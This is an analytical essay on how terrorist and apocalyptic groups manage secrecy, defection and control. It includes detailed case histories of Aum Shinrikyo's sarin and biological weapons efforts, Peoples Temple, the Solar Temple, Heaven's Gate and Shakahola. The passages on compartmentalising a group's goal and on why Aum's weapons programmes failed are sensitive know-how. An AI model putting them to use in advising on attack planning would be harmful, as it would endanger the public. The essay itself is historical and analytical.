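Records help a leader judge whether an attack failed through laziness, theft or bad luck, which can be worked out only from an operative's conduct over time. Shapiro and Siegel use a mathematical model to show why memory matters when a leader has only two middlemen, one better than the other. If the leader always used the better one, that person could pocket some of the money without fear of losing the job. The leader can do better by threatening to switch to the worse middleman for a while after a failure, but the threat works only if both sides know enough about past conduct. This strategy also means that a small group may deliberately keep using unreliable people, whom a government may find easier to buy off.

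To see how common these problems are, Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by members of 32 terrorist groups active since 1880. Fifty-seven memoirs described serious conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned records that could have helped the authorities find or disrupt the group. The last figure may be too low, since memoir writers have little reason to describe paperwork. However, members who died for their group wrote no memoirs, and at least 76 of the 90 came from nationalist or social revolutionary groups. The memoirs are therefore better evidence about political violence in general than about sects that expect the end of the world.

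Documents from the Islamic State of Iraq, which coalition forces captured near Sinjar in 2007, show that even a group in which many members expect to die may keep careful accounts. The group required two signatures for every payment, one to confirm receipt and one to show how the money was spent. It recorded whether each new arrival would serve as a fighter or a "martyr". In one memo, it ordered local leaders to send weekly reports but keep no copies, because of the danger. The paperwork nevertheless became more detailed over time, which suggests that the leaders thought control was worth the risk.

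The dilemma is more severe for some groups than for others. In a review of Shapiro's book, Marone (2014) lists four things that affect it: how far members' wishes differ from their leaders', how selective the violence must be, how uncertain operatives are about which attacks will help, and how much pressure the government applies. A group that wants to kill indiscriminately needs little control over whom its members attack. But it still has to control money and timing, because a follower who steals from the laboratory or attacks too early can ruin the plan. Its members' wishes may also differ greatly from the leader's if most of them would reject the final goal.

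Good management can also ease the trade-off. Between 1976 and 1979, the Provisional IRA moved its military operations into small cells, set up an internal security squad and trained its members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro put this down to new organisational methods, which he considered rare among terrorists. Marone questions whether they are rare and whether the trade-off is as rigid as Shapiro thought.

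### How soon would someone talk?

Berman and Laitin's *Hard Targets* (2005) observes that defection by any operative in a suicide attack endangers the entire organisation. The same is probably true of a secret weapons project. A short calculation shows how quickly the danger grows with the size of the group and the length of the project.

Suppose each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of defecting in any year. In a group of five, the chance that nobody defects within a year is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90 per cent, so the chance of at least one defection is about 10 per cent. In general, the chance of at least one defection is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>, where *p* is each member's yearly chance of defecting, *n* is the number of members and *t* is the number of years.

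| Members | Chance of a defection in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

The 2 per cent rate is illustrative, and real rates may be very different. A defection harms the group only if someone acts on it. If the authorities ignored half of all defectors, the chance that a group of 20 would face action within five years would fall from 87 to 63 per cent.

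The assumption that members decide independently matters even more. Members of an isolated group hear the same news from the same leader, so they may all stay loyal or all lose faith together. In the extreme case, where either everyone defects or no one does, 20 members are no more likely to leak than one, and the chance of a leak over five years is only about 10 per cent. For real groups, the chance is probably between 10 and 87 per cent. A shared shock, such as a failed prophecy, could make many members of a closely knit group defect at once.

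If threats cut each member's yearly chance of defecting from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the risk that at least one of 20 members defects within five years would fall to 39 per cent. But fear can also drive people out if they see that loyalty won't protect them. In the Algerian group GIA, the killers of a fund-raiser claimed he was an informer, while other members believed the killers wanted to hide their own thefts. If fear raised the yearly chance of defecting to 4 per cent, the five-year risk would be 98 per cent.

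### Why strict groups may be more competent

Groups can also reduce defections by choosing their members better. In *The Market for Martyrs*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone argues that burdensome restrictions on diet, dress and sexual conduct can help a group produce things its members enjoy together, such as religious fellowship, which depends on everyone's effort. A half-hearted member can enjoy the singing and mutual aid while contributing little. Leaders can't easily measure devotion, but they can see whether someone wears the required clothes or keeps the required diet.

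Suppose membership is worth 15 units to a devoted person and six to a half-hearted one. A rule that reduces that value by ten units for each member will drive away the half-hearted person. The devoted person still gains five units, and may gain more because the remaining members contribute more to the group. A rule that looks pointless to outsiders can therefore be useful even if everyone involved is perfectly rational. Iannaccone also points out that studies do not trace religious self-sacrifice to depression, obsession or other forms of irrationality. An analyst should not assume that people willing to make extreme sacrifices are too disturbed to carry out a plan.

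The effect on secrecy could be large. A group might have 19 members who each have a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of defecting, and one half-hearted member with a 30 per cent chance. The average member's chance is about 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one defection within a year is 36 per cent. If strict rules drove the half-hearted member away before he learned anything important, that chance would fall to 9 per cent.

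*Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods* (Berman and Laitin, 2008) applies this reasoning to Hamas, Hezbollah, the Taliban and similar groups, treating them as clubs that provide local services where the government does not and require sacrifices from their members. These sacrifices make the groups well suited to solving the severe problems of control that terrorists face. Berman and Laitin do not think a shortage of volunteers is the main obstacle to suicide attacks. In their Middle Eastern data, radical religious clubs were more lethal, and chose suicide attacks more often, when they also provided harmless local services.

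The club model explains how extreme commitment can make a group more capable, which is a serious problem for anyone who assumes fanatics are incompetent. It does not explain why a group would want to destroy itself. A club that runs clinics and schools gives its members a reason to want it to last, even if it sends a few of them to die. An apocalyptic sect offers less of a future on Earth, though it may still provide companionship and the promise of salvation.

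Strictness alone also does little to predict whether a group will be violent. In *Religious extremism*, Iannaccone and Berman challenge explanations of religious violence that emphasise militant theology, and instead stress sects' ability to produce shared benefits. The same discipline can support a charity or a bombing campaign. *A Theory of Liberal Churches* (Makowsky, 2010) adds that the club theory deals less well with groups that demand moderate sacrifice, so it is a poor guide to what happens when such a group becomes slightly stricter. Strict demands may also leave a group without some of the experts it needs, since a chemist with a good career has more to give up than someone with few prospects.

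### How a group can serve a goal few members hold

Strict rules test whether people will obey and make sacrifices, but a member can pass every test without knowing the leader's final goal. A leader who controls information can therefore use members' work for a goal they don't know about. One member might buy chemicals for what she believes is a farm, another might keep the accounts of a company that he thinks supports a temple, and a third might prepare weapons in the belief that they are for self-defence. Each has an acceptable reason for the work, and only a few people need to know the whole plan. Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle is the best-known example of such a group.

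Shapiro's model helps explain when leaders will keep such secrets. In the model, the leader knows the best target, θ, but the operative does not. The operative would prefer to attack θ − *d*, where *d* measures how far their wishes differ. Information from the leader could help the operative choose, but sending it increases the risk of discovery, and disagreement makes the leader's guidance harder to believe. Shapiro's leaders want operatives to hit the right targets, but a leader whose real goal would horrify the operatives has a further reason to say nothing or to lie.

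Secrecy within the group reduces the risk of the most damaging leaks. If only five of 20 members know the final goal, the chance that at least one of them will defect within five years is 40 per cent, on the same assumptions as before. The other 15 can still report stolen money or illegal weapons, but they can't reveal a plan they have never heard of. A defector may therefore honestly tell defenders that the group is harmless, or dangerous only to its rivals.

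But people who don't know what they are working towards can't correct mistakes or improvise when a plan goes wrong. Specialists may also guess the purpose from the materials. Shapiro notes that demands for reports reveal a leader's priorities to subordinates. Someone who has to account for every gram of one chemical, for example, will realise that it matters.

### Predictions that case histories can test

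If these arguments are right about the danger of attrition and leaks, groups with self-destructive goals should be short-lived. A fair test would compare their lifespans with those of groups of similar size and secrecy that want to survive, because many small groups fail whatever their goals. It would start counting when a group adopts the self-destructive goal, since a sect may exist peacefully for years before that. A large group that actively worked for decades on a plan to destroy itself or everyone else would be strong evidence against this prediction.

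The number of people who know the final goal should also be small, even in a group with thousands of members. The club model allows this number to be larger in very strict, isolated groups, where members are less likely to defect. But if hundreds of ordinary recruits knowingly worked towards their own deaths and everyone else's, secrecy would not be needed to explain their cooperation.

Wilson's and Michels's ideas suggest that a group will drift towards milder aims as it gains property and paid staff. Its leaders might postpone the predicted catastrophe or move money from weapons to buildings. The change may appear in the group's spending even if its doctrine stays the same. A group that grew richer while putting more of its money into destruction would show that this drift does not always happen, at least under a leader with enough control.

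Finally, most groups can be expected to hide, bargain, scatter or surrender when the authorities close in, but a group that ranks its goal above survival may respond differently. Its only reason for caution may have been to keep its plan secret, so once the police discover the plan, it might attack early with whatever it has. If it can no longer reach outsiders, it might kill its own members, who are close at hand and used to obeying. Deaths soon after a raid, a defection or an official inquiry would fit this account. If a group dies at a time it chose long before, with no one threatening it, its beliefs explain the deaths better than outside pressure does.

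## A detailed case history: Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, and hospitals treated about 6,000. The group had money, laboratories, trained scientists and a doctrine about the end of the world, so it is an obvious test of whether a capable organisation can hold a self-destructive goal. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, call the group the most ambitious terrorist group ever to seek chemical and biological weapons.

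### What the prisoners' testimony can show

Their study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, relies on interviews with former members, many of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began visiting prisoners in the Tokyo Detention House in about 2008 and returned with a larger team in 2010. Bleek notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

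The prisoners' testimony is good evidence of what they witnessed, such as who gave an order and whether anyone objected. It is weaker on quantities and dates, because they were recalling events from 15 or 20 years earlier, and weakest on what the leader privately intended. A condemned disciple may also have a reason to say that his leader controlled him.

The interview conditions made errors more likely. Danzig and colleagues could talk to a prisoner for an hour at most and could not record the conversation, and only two of the team spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, showed no willingness to talk to them. In the first edition of their report, in 2011, they wrote that Aum's sarin factory had produced a small amount. After further interviews, they corrected this in the second edition, concluding that all the sarin had come from laboratories. One prisoner, the doctor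 Tomomasa Nakagawa, knew the programme well and believed that the group would have achieved mass production within a few more years, though this was a guess.

### From yoga school to commune

The group's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was born into a poor family in 1955, blind in one eye and with little sight in the other. He sold acupuncture and herbal remedies in Tokyo before opening a yoga studio there in 1984. The next year a popular magazine printed a photograph in which he seemed to float in the air, and the photograph attracted many recruits. In 1987 he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo and himself Shoko Asahara.

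His message at that time was hopeful. He taught that the world was heading for catastrophe, but that Aum could prevent it by producing 30,000 spiritually advanced monks and nuns. Anyone who took vows had to break with family and friends and give the group everything they owned.

| Year | Members in Japan | Monks and nuns |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | about 35 (early in the year) | 3 |
| 1987 | 1,300 (July) | 30 |
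| 1988 | about 2,300 (summer) | 117 |
| 1989 | about 4,000 | 390 |
| 1995 | about 10,000 | about 1,100 |

The figures up to 1989 come from Danzig and colleagues, who count monks and nuns at the end of each year. Those for 1995 come from the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, an online history of the group. Other estimates of monks and nuns are higher, but still below 3,000. Aum was growing quickly but was far below 30,000. In August 1988 it opened a commune near Mount Fuji, and around the same time Asahara began to speak of saving only his own community.

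### The first killings

In September 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima died by accident during religious training. Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and a scandal would have hurt its chances. Asahara asked his senior followers for their opinions in a way that made his own wishes plain. Nobody objected, and they secretly burned the body.

Majima's friend Shuji Taguchi knew about the cover-up and decided to leave. In February 1989 five senior members strangled him on Asahara's orders. Two months later Asahara gave a sermon that reinterpreted *poa*, a Buddhist practice for guiding the spirits of the dead towards a better rebirth. He now taught that an enlightened person could kill someone who was building up bad karma and so save the victim from hell.

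That November, six members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum's recruits, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. A few days later Asahara called the killers together, and an aide read them the criminal law, under which their penalty was death. Nobody mentioned Sakamoto, but the killers understood that they could no longer leave Aum safely.

The prisoners' testimony helps to explain why so few people refused. One of them, Toshihiro Ouchi, said at his trial that Asahara always assigned a crime to several people, who watched one another and each assumed someone else would object if it was wrong. Nakagawa, who took part in the Sakamoto murders, became nervous and depressed afterwards, and Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa told interviewers that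 this had built his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether he had regretted any of the later violence, he said unfortunately he had not.

Aum's leaders treated second thoughts as a spiritual illness and had a method for suppressing them.

### From the election to the subway

During 1989 Asahara decided to hasten the end of the world and told a senior follower, Fumihiro Joyu, to prepare to turn the religious organisation into a military one. He then put this off to run for parliament. According to Danzig and colleagues, he reasoned that if he could not win control of the country by election, that would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction.

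Aum fielded 25 candidates in the February 1990 election and spent about $7 million. All lost, and Asahara received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He blamed an international conspiracy and ordered four of his senior followers to obtain botulinum toxin. That spring the group released what it believed to be the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. The releases made no one ill and went unnoticed outside Aum.

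The group tried anthrax and botulinum toxin again in 1993, without success. By then its chemists had begun to make sarin. On 27 June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case involving Aum. The attack killed seven people and injured more than 500. In the same month Aum declared its independence from Japan and set up a government of 22 ministries with Asahara as sacred ruler.

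In March 1995 police were preparing to raid Aum over the abduction of a member's brother. Asahara learned of the plan and on 18 March ordered an attack on Tokyo, which his followers carried out two days later. The police raided Aum's buildings on 22 March and arrested Asahara in May.

### What did Asahara want?

Asahara might have wanted everyone dead, or a war that his followers would survive, or merely relief from lawyers, judges and the police. In *Destroying the World to Save It*, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that Asahara wanted an apocalyptic war. Lifton worked on the subject for three years and interviewed ten former members in depth, according to The Japan Times' review of the book, *An unnerving glance into the abyss* (1999).

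In an interview with Lawrence Shainberg for a Buddhist magazine, Lifton said that Aum wanted to destroy the world to cleanse it of defilement, so that a pure people could take its place. The group had planned a far larger sarin attack on Tokyo for November 1995, which he thought could have killed hundreds of thousands or even millions. Its leaders hoped to set off a third world war. Several former members described the same vision to Lifton, in which cities burn and crumble into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners meditates quietly somewhere the fires have not reached.

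Lifton thinks Asahara was a megalomaniac from the beginning and broke down when outsiders threatened his control. *Destroying the world to save It*, Radicalisation Research's summary of Lifton's book, calls the book valuable on psychology but says it has little analysis of how events inside Aum affected what the group did.

Ian Reader, a British scholar of Japanese religions, puts those events at the centre of his explanation. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's account, which follows his research closely, attributes the violence mainly to the group's own failures. In autumn 1988, before Aum faced any serious outside pressure, Asahara began having followers beaten because too few of them were making spiritual progress and his mission was falling behind. Then came the accidental death, the cover-up, the murder of a witness and a new doctrine to justify the murder. In *Globally Aum*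 (2012), Reader calls the failure to attract a large following a significant factor in the turn to violence. As the group's troubles grew, Asahara also brought the date of the final war forward from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995.

The order of events supports Reader's account of how the goal arose. Asahara first spoke of preventing the catastrophe, then of surviving it and finally of causing it, and his sermon on killing as salvation came after the first murder. But parts of the later doctrine appeared early, which supports Lifton. In 1985 Asahara was already telling people about an old man on a mountain who had predicted ruin that only the virtuous would survive. Repeated failure probably led him to rely on a part of his message that had once mattered less. The two accounts differ much less about the final years, and both describe a leader who by then expected a war that only his followers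 would survive.

In 1990, while his senior followers were preparing to release botulinum toxin around Tokyo, Asahara told the membership to come to a seminar on Ishigaki, an island in the far south of Japan, to escape a coming disaster. About 1,000 people went. This is the strongest evidence that he expected survivors, because a leader who wanted everyone dead would have had no reason to move them. A more cynical explanation is that the seminar was a recruiting event, since many of those who attended took vows there, which meant handing over their property. But he could have held a recruiting event anywhere and at any time.

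Pressure from the police explains some of Aum's attacks but not the whole programme. The subway attack converged on Kasumigaseki station, next to the headquarters of the national police. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Asahara was more likely trying to disrupt the police than to begin his cosmic war, and Lifton also calls the attack an improvised response to the coming raid. Aum's other known killings also had practical purposes, which were to silence witnesses and critics, strike at judges or help get money. But the police were hardly troubling Aum when it tried to poison Tokyo in 1990, so self-protection is a poor explanation for that attempt or for the years of work that followed.

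Aum therefore expected to survive, and its final goal was a purified world. Lifton describes a belief that everyone must be killed to purify the world, but "everyone" did not include Aum's own members. A world war would very probably have destroyed a group based near Tokyo, but its members seem to have believed otherwise. In court Asahara denied responsibility and blamed his disciples for the crimes, which suggests that he cared about his own survival. Aum is good evidence that an organised group can want to end civilisation, but not that such a group can want to die.

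### How capable was Aum?

Aum was rich for a terrorist group. New monks and nuns gave up all they had, and other followers paid thousands of dollars for a single ritual. Bleek reports that the group controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990 it used a dummy company to buy land for a new commune. It also bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium.

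Aum also had educated members. Hideo Murai, who oversaw much of the weapons work, had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at a large steel company. Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Nakagawa was a doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, who made the sarin, had a master's degree in chemistry. These men gave up careers or good prospects to join a strict group. Several of them wanted to understand odd mental experiences that their teachers or doctors could not explain.

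Aum also kept its weapons and its plans for violence secret from most of its members. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped to staff the weapons facilities, but Bleek thinks that many did so without knowing what they were for. Lifton likewise found that most ordinary members knew nothing of either the weapons or the plans. They did know the doctrine, because Asahara preached openly about Armageddon and members sang songs in praise of sarin. The leaders therefore only had to hide that they were preparing to bring about the end of the world themselves.

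Danzig and colleagues were most impressed by the group's persistence. Before the subway attack, Aum had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against 11, despite repeated failures and accidents. As Aum gained property and full-time members, it put more of its resources into weapons. Because nobody could contradict the leader, the usual pressure towards moderation had little effect.

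Despite Aum's great effort, its biological programme is not known to have harmed anyone. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness. Aum found no clear toxic effect when it tested the product on mice, and it still released material of this kind in Tokyo.

Some of these failures came from the way Asahara chose and directed people. He gave rank, trust and technical authority to followers who showed devotion through harsh religious exercises. A physics specialist was responsible for making the botulinum toxin under Endo, whose training was in viruses rather than bacteria. Tsuchiya, the most useful chemist, spent his first year in the commune on spiritual training.

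The leaders were also easily distracted. Bleek describes them as having short attention spans and little patience with technical problems. They took an interest in ray guns and giant mirrors in space, and several members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. After the biological attacks failed, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

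Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's hierarchy both helped and harmed it. Asahara could start and fund a programme without asking anyone, but this left decisions with people who were badly placed to judge the science. Secrecy also harmed Aum, as the terrorist's dilemma would predict, because only the inner circle could do the main work and Aum could not use most of its members' skills. Devotion made members willing to keep an extreme goal, but it was a poor basis for choosing a microbiologist.

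Aum's two large sarin attacks killed 20 people in all, far fewer than its leaders had hoped. The subway attack did not show the group's full capability, because Asahara had allowed only two days to prepare it, and Danzig and colleagues judge that the chemical programme was capable of more. Bleek finds the failure of the biological programme only partly reassuring. It suggests that biological weapons are harder to make than people often say, but much of the failure came from Aum's own bungling, and another group might be less inept.

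### Why the police were slow

Police had reasons to suspect Aum more than five years before the subway attack. When Sakamoto and his family vanished in November 1989, relatives found his wallet untouched and no sign of a burglary. There was also an Aum badge in the apartment. Investigators went to question Asahara 16 days after the murders, but he had already left for Aum's office in Bonn with several of the killers.

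Tokyo's government registered Aum as a religion in August 1989, which gave it tax advantages and legal safeguards against interference by the state. The city had at first refused because parents complained that Aum was taking their children, but it gave in after members pestered officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor. Once registered, Aum described any criticism as religious persecution, and officials were reluctant to investigate a religion. Divided jurisdiction and a lack of initiative among investigators slowed them further.

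The police also missed physical evidence. In 1993 people living near one of Aum's buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell during an attempted anthrax attack. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack. Inside information did not reach them either. Kazuaki Okazaki, one of Sakamoto's killers, fled in 1990 with $1.5 million of Aum's money, then bargained with Asahara for a share of it in return for his silence.

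Even so, a little police work delayed Aum by more than a year, though it did not change what the group's leaders wanted. In autumn 1990 officers arrested three of them for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, and the biological programme did not revive until 1992.

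### A poisoning with an ordinary aim

A group's choice of weapon doesn't show what its goals are. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a town of about 2,500 people in rural Oregon, poisoned residents of the nearby city of The Dalles with *Salmonella*. They had a limited political aim, which was to win two of the three seats on the county's governing board by keeping other voters at home on election day (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025, *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*). Working from a small laboratory, they made 751 people ill and killed nobody, whereas Aum's much larger biological programme apparently harmed no one. The nurse in charge, Ma Anand Puja, seems to have owed her position to loyalty more than ability, much like Aum's scientists, and most of her staff knew nothing of the project. Public health investigators at first blamed careless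 food handling, and the truth came out only as the commune was collapsing the following year.

### What one case can prove

Aum shows that educated people backed by a large organisation can work for years towards a catastrophe for nearly everyone else, so competence alone does not guarantee moderate goals. We cannot infer from one case how common such groups are, and we can infer little about how skilled the next one would be.

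Reader describes how governments drew broader conclusions from the Aum case. Two White House officials of the time, Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, recalled that nobody in the American administration had heard of Aum before the subway attack. By the late 1990s many officials assumed that future terrorism would be chemical or biological, indiscriminate and inspired by religion. A few specialists objected, including David Rapoport, who thought it wildly inaccurate to say that terrorism had crossed a threshold and wanted security agencies to keep focusing on conventional weapons. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, strategists debated whether the concern with Aum had led the United States to underestimate attacks of that kind. Biological attacks have remained very rare.

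The aftermath in Japan shows how far the goal depended on one man and his circle. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left after the arrests. Those who remained renounced violence and the doctrine that had justified it, and in 2000 they renamed the group Aleph. It split in 2007, when Joyu founded Hikari no Wa. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, a background article that relies on American government figures from about 2010, puts the remaining membership at about 1,500. The organisation gave up its plan to end the world and survived, as theorists who stress institutional survival might expect, but only after the police had removed everyone who was carrying out the plan.

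Opinions differ on how dangerous the successor groups are. In The Sun's *Deadly plot doomsday cult behind gas attack that left 6,000 injured*, a tabloid article written 31 years after the attack, the social psychologist Kimiaki Nishida says there is no sign that Aleph has members able to make chemical weapons. The article also repeats an intelligence official's warning that all three successor groups have dangerous elements. It describes a visitor to an Aleph building who saw walls covered with photographs of Asahara, so at least some members remained loyal to their old leader.

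Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his senior followers in July 2018, ending any chance of further testimony from the people who had known the most. Those executed included Nakagawa and Tsuchiya, who had spoken to Danzig's team, and Endo, who never had. Because the state chose the time and manner of their deaths, the executions are not evidence of whether these men had been willing to die for their goal.

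## Case histories of mass suicide and of plans for human extinction

Aum Shinrikyo wanted a catastrophe that its own members would survive. Four other groups caused the deaths of their own members: Peoples Temple, the Order of the Solar Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Kenyan church behind the Shakahola deaths. A few other people have wanted all or nearly all of humanity dead, but most of them acted alone or in very small groups.

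### Peoples Temple

Jim Jones founded Peoples Temple in Indianapolis in the 1950s and moved it to California in 1965. The Temple combined Christian worship with socialism and racial equality, and had several thousand members at its height. It ran care homes, and its volunteers were useful enough to politicians that Jones became chairman of San Francisco's public housing authority. In 1977, as former members began talking to journalists, he moved to Jonestown, a farming settlement his followers had built in the jungle of Guyana. About 1,000 people lived there by the following year.

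On 18 November 1978, 918 people died in Guyana. Leo Ryan, an American congressman, had come to Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement, to investigate complaints from members' relatives, and some residents had asked to leave with him. Temple gunmen killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members at a nearby airstrip. Jim Jones, the Temple's leader, then told his followers that soldiers would come for them and their children, and 909 people died at Jonestown, including Jones and about 300 children. Four more died at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital.

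Jones made the decision. He had talked about collective suicide for years and had put his followers through rehearsals. On a surviving tape of the final meeting, a member named Christine Miller asks whether they could go to the Soviet Union instead and says that the children deserve to live, but the crowd shouts her down.

Nobody knows how many of the adults at Jonestown consented to die. Armed guards surrounded the meeting, and witnesses who escaped described both willing and unwilling deaths. Pathologists carried out only seven autopsies, so the physical evidence can't show how many adults consented. The children could not consent, so at least a third of the deaths were murders.

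Events in Georgetown, 150 miles from Jonestown, suggest that the group's control over its members depended heavily on Jones's presence. The group kept a crowd of 900 obedient at Jonestown, but had little hold over the members in Georgetown. Jones sent word by radio that they should die too. One loyal aide, Sharon Amos, died with her three children, but the others, including Jones's own sons, did not follow.

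Peoples Temple was a capable organisation by most standards. It had moved hundreds of people to another continent and held millions of dollars in foreign banks. Its leaders left letters giving more than $7 million to the Soviet Communist Party, so they wanted something of their cause to outlast them. But the Temple was at its most capable in California, well before the deaths. Jonestown never grew enough food for itself, and by the end its leader, Jim Jones, was ill and dependent on drugs.

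### The Order of the Solar Temple

Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret founded the Order of the Solar Temple in Geneva in 1984. Jouret was a doctor who practised homoeopathy and lectured widely. The order had about 440 members in 1989, mostly in France, Switzerland and Quebec, many of them prosperous professionals. Its leaders taught that death would be a "transit" to a higher existence, which they associated with the star Sirius.

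In the autumn of 1994, 53 people died in Quebec and at two places in Switzerland. Another 16 died in the French Alps in December 1995, and five more in Quebec in March 1997, for a total of 74.

Members of the Order of the Solar Temple died in different ways and for different reasons. Accounts of the 1994 investigation usually divide the dead into about 15 members of the inner circle who killed themselves, about 30 people whom others killed with varying degrees of consent, and seven or eight whom the leaders had killed as traitors. Those killed as traitors included Tony Dutoit, who had helped to stage the order's supposed miracles and had told others how he did it. The killers also murdered his wife and their baby, whom Joseph Di Mambro, one of the order's leaders, had called the Antichrist.

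The leaders carefully planned the deaths, which took place on two continents within a few days, and posted explanations to journalists and scholars. But the order was in decline. Members had left or asked for their money back, Di Mambro was ill, and in 1993 the Quebec police had arrested people close to Jouret for trying to buy illegal guns.

Di Mambro and Jouret both died in 1994, so neither could have ordered the deaths in 1995 and 1997. The members who died in those years had read about the murders and the fake miracles in the newspapers, and some of them still chose to die. In 1997 three teenagers persuaded their parents' group to let them live. A self-destructive goal can therefore persist after the leader who set it dies, at least among a few devoted followers, so removing a leader doesn't always end the danger.

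### Heaven's Gate

Heaven's Gate began with Marshall Applewhite, a music teacher, and Bonnie Lu Nettles, a nurse, who met in Texas in 1972. They taught that a physical heaven, the Next Level, existed in space, and that people could enter it by giving up every human attachment. In 1975 about 20 people left their homes to join them after a single meeting in Oregon, and the story made the national news.

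Two sociologists, Robert Balch and David Taylor, joined the group under cover that year and travelled with it for several weeks. They found that most recruits were spiritual seekers who had already tried other teachings. Members could leave whenever they liked, and many did. The group had grown to about 200 people, but it soon shrank to a few dozen who accepted a monastic life with common clothing, no sex and a partner to check each person's conduct. These demands drove out the less committed members, as economists who study strict churches would predict.

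At first the members expected to board a spacecraft alive. Nettles's death from cancer in 1985 was hard to reconcile with that belief, and Applewhite began to teach that the body was only a vehicle and that the soul could go on without it. Under this new teaching, suicide could be a route to the Next Level, but the group lived on for 12 more years.

In the 1990s the members supported themselves partly through a web-design business called Higher Source. Its clients included the San Diego Polo Club, and customers found the members polite and competent. In October 1996 they rented a large house in Rancho Santa Fe, near San Diego, for about $7,000 a month. The business never became the group's purpose. The members drew no salaries and owned almost nothing, so none of them stood to lose a career or a fortune. They therefore lacked some of the reasons to carry on that theorists of organisations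 might expect a business and a comfortable house to provide.

Applewhite took the approach of the comet Hale-Bopp as the sign that a spacecraft had come for the group. The members recorded farewell videos, in which most of them look cheerful, updated their website, and prepared packages for former members. In late March 1997 all 39 people in the house died, including Applewhite. They were aged 26 to 72, and many had belonged to the group since the 1970s. They died in three groups over about three days, and those still alive tidied up after those who had died. The last to die had therefore seen what they were about to do and had time to stop.

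No one was threatening Heaven's Gate when its members killed themselves. The police were not planning a raid, no official was investigating the group, and it was not short of money. The sociologist John R. Hall distinguishes deaths that believers see as an escape to a better existence from deaths in a conflict with outsiders, as at Jonestown. Heaven's Gate is close to a pure case of the first kind.

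The evidence that members consented is also stronger than in the other groups. All the dead were adults, the house had no guards, and one member, Rio DiAngelo, had left a few weeks earlier with Applewhite's approval. Two former members later killed themselves to follow the group, without anyone there to coerce them. But consent is a matter of degree. The members had spent years cutting themselves off from family and deferring to Applewhite on matters large and small, and several of the men, like Applewhite himself, had been castrated. Someone who has obeyed a leader for 20 years may find it hard to refuse a request to die, even when free to leave.

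An analyst who relied on the group's public statements could easily have missed the danger. Its website had a page headed "Our Position Against Suicide". On that page, the group defined suicide as turning away from the Next Level when it was on offer, and wrote that members might have to leave their bodies behind. The members' conduct would have been just as reassuring as that heading, since they paid their rent and finished their clients' work.

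Heaven's Gate is good evidence that a stable, law-abiding and competent group can carry out a plan to end itself. It is weaker evidence about capability, because the 39 people involved, who ran a small web company, needed no advanced science and little secrecy. They also had no wish to hurt anyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman list Heaven's Gate with Aum as a group that believed the corrupt world must perish. Applewhite did teach that the Earth was about to be "recycled", but he expected the beings of the Next Level to do it.

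The members expected to go on living in new bodies, so one could object that their goal was not self-destructive. But they knew that their current bodies would die and that the group would vanish from the Earth. This is what matters to anyone trying to deter or prevent such an act, because a threat of death would have been useless against them.

### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, founded the Good News International Church in Kenya in 2003. CBS News' *Doomsday cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* reports that the church attracted thousands of people and had branches in Nairobi and along the coast. Mackenzie preached against schooling and modern medicine, and some followers trusted him because they thought he had predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. He said he had closed the church in 2019. Followers then moved to a remote ranch in Shakahola forest, where he told them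 to fast to death in order to meet Jesus.

The police arrested Mackenzie in April 2023, after a rights group raised the alarm, and found hundreds of shallow graves. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights documented 448 deaths according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), or 429 according to CBS News.

The settlement's organisation was simple but effective. Witnesses described village elders, guards, grave diggers and cooks (The Star, 2026). Mackenzie divided his followers into smaller groups with biblical names, and members of a group apparently died and were buried together. He also set the order in which people would die, with children first, then women, then men, and himself last. Unlike Jones, Di Mambro and Applewhite, who all died with their followers, Mackenzie was still alive when the police came, so nobody can say whether he would have kept to his plan.

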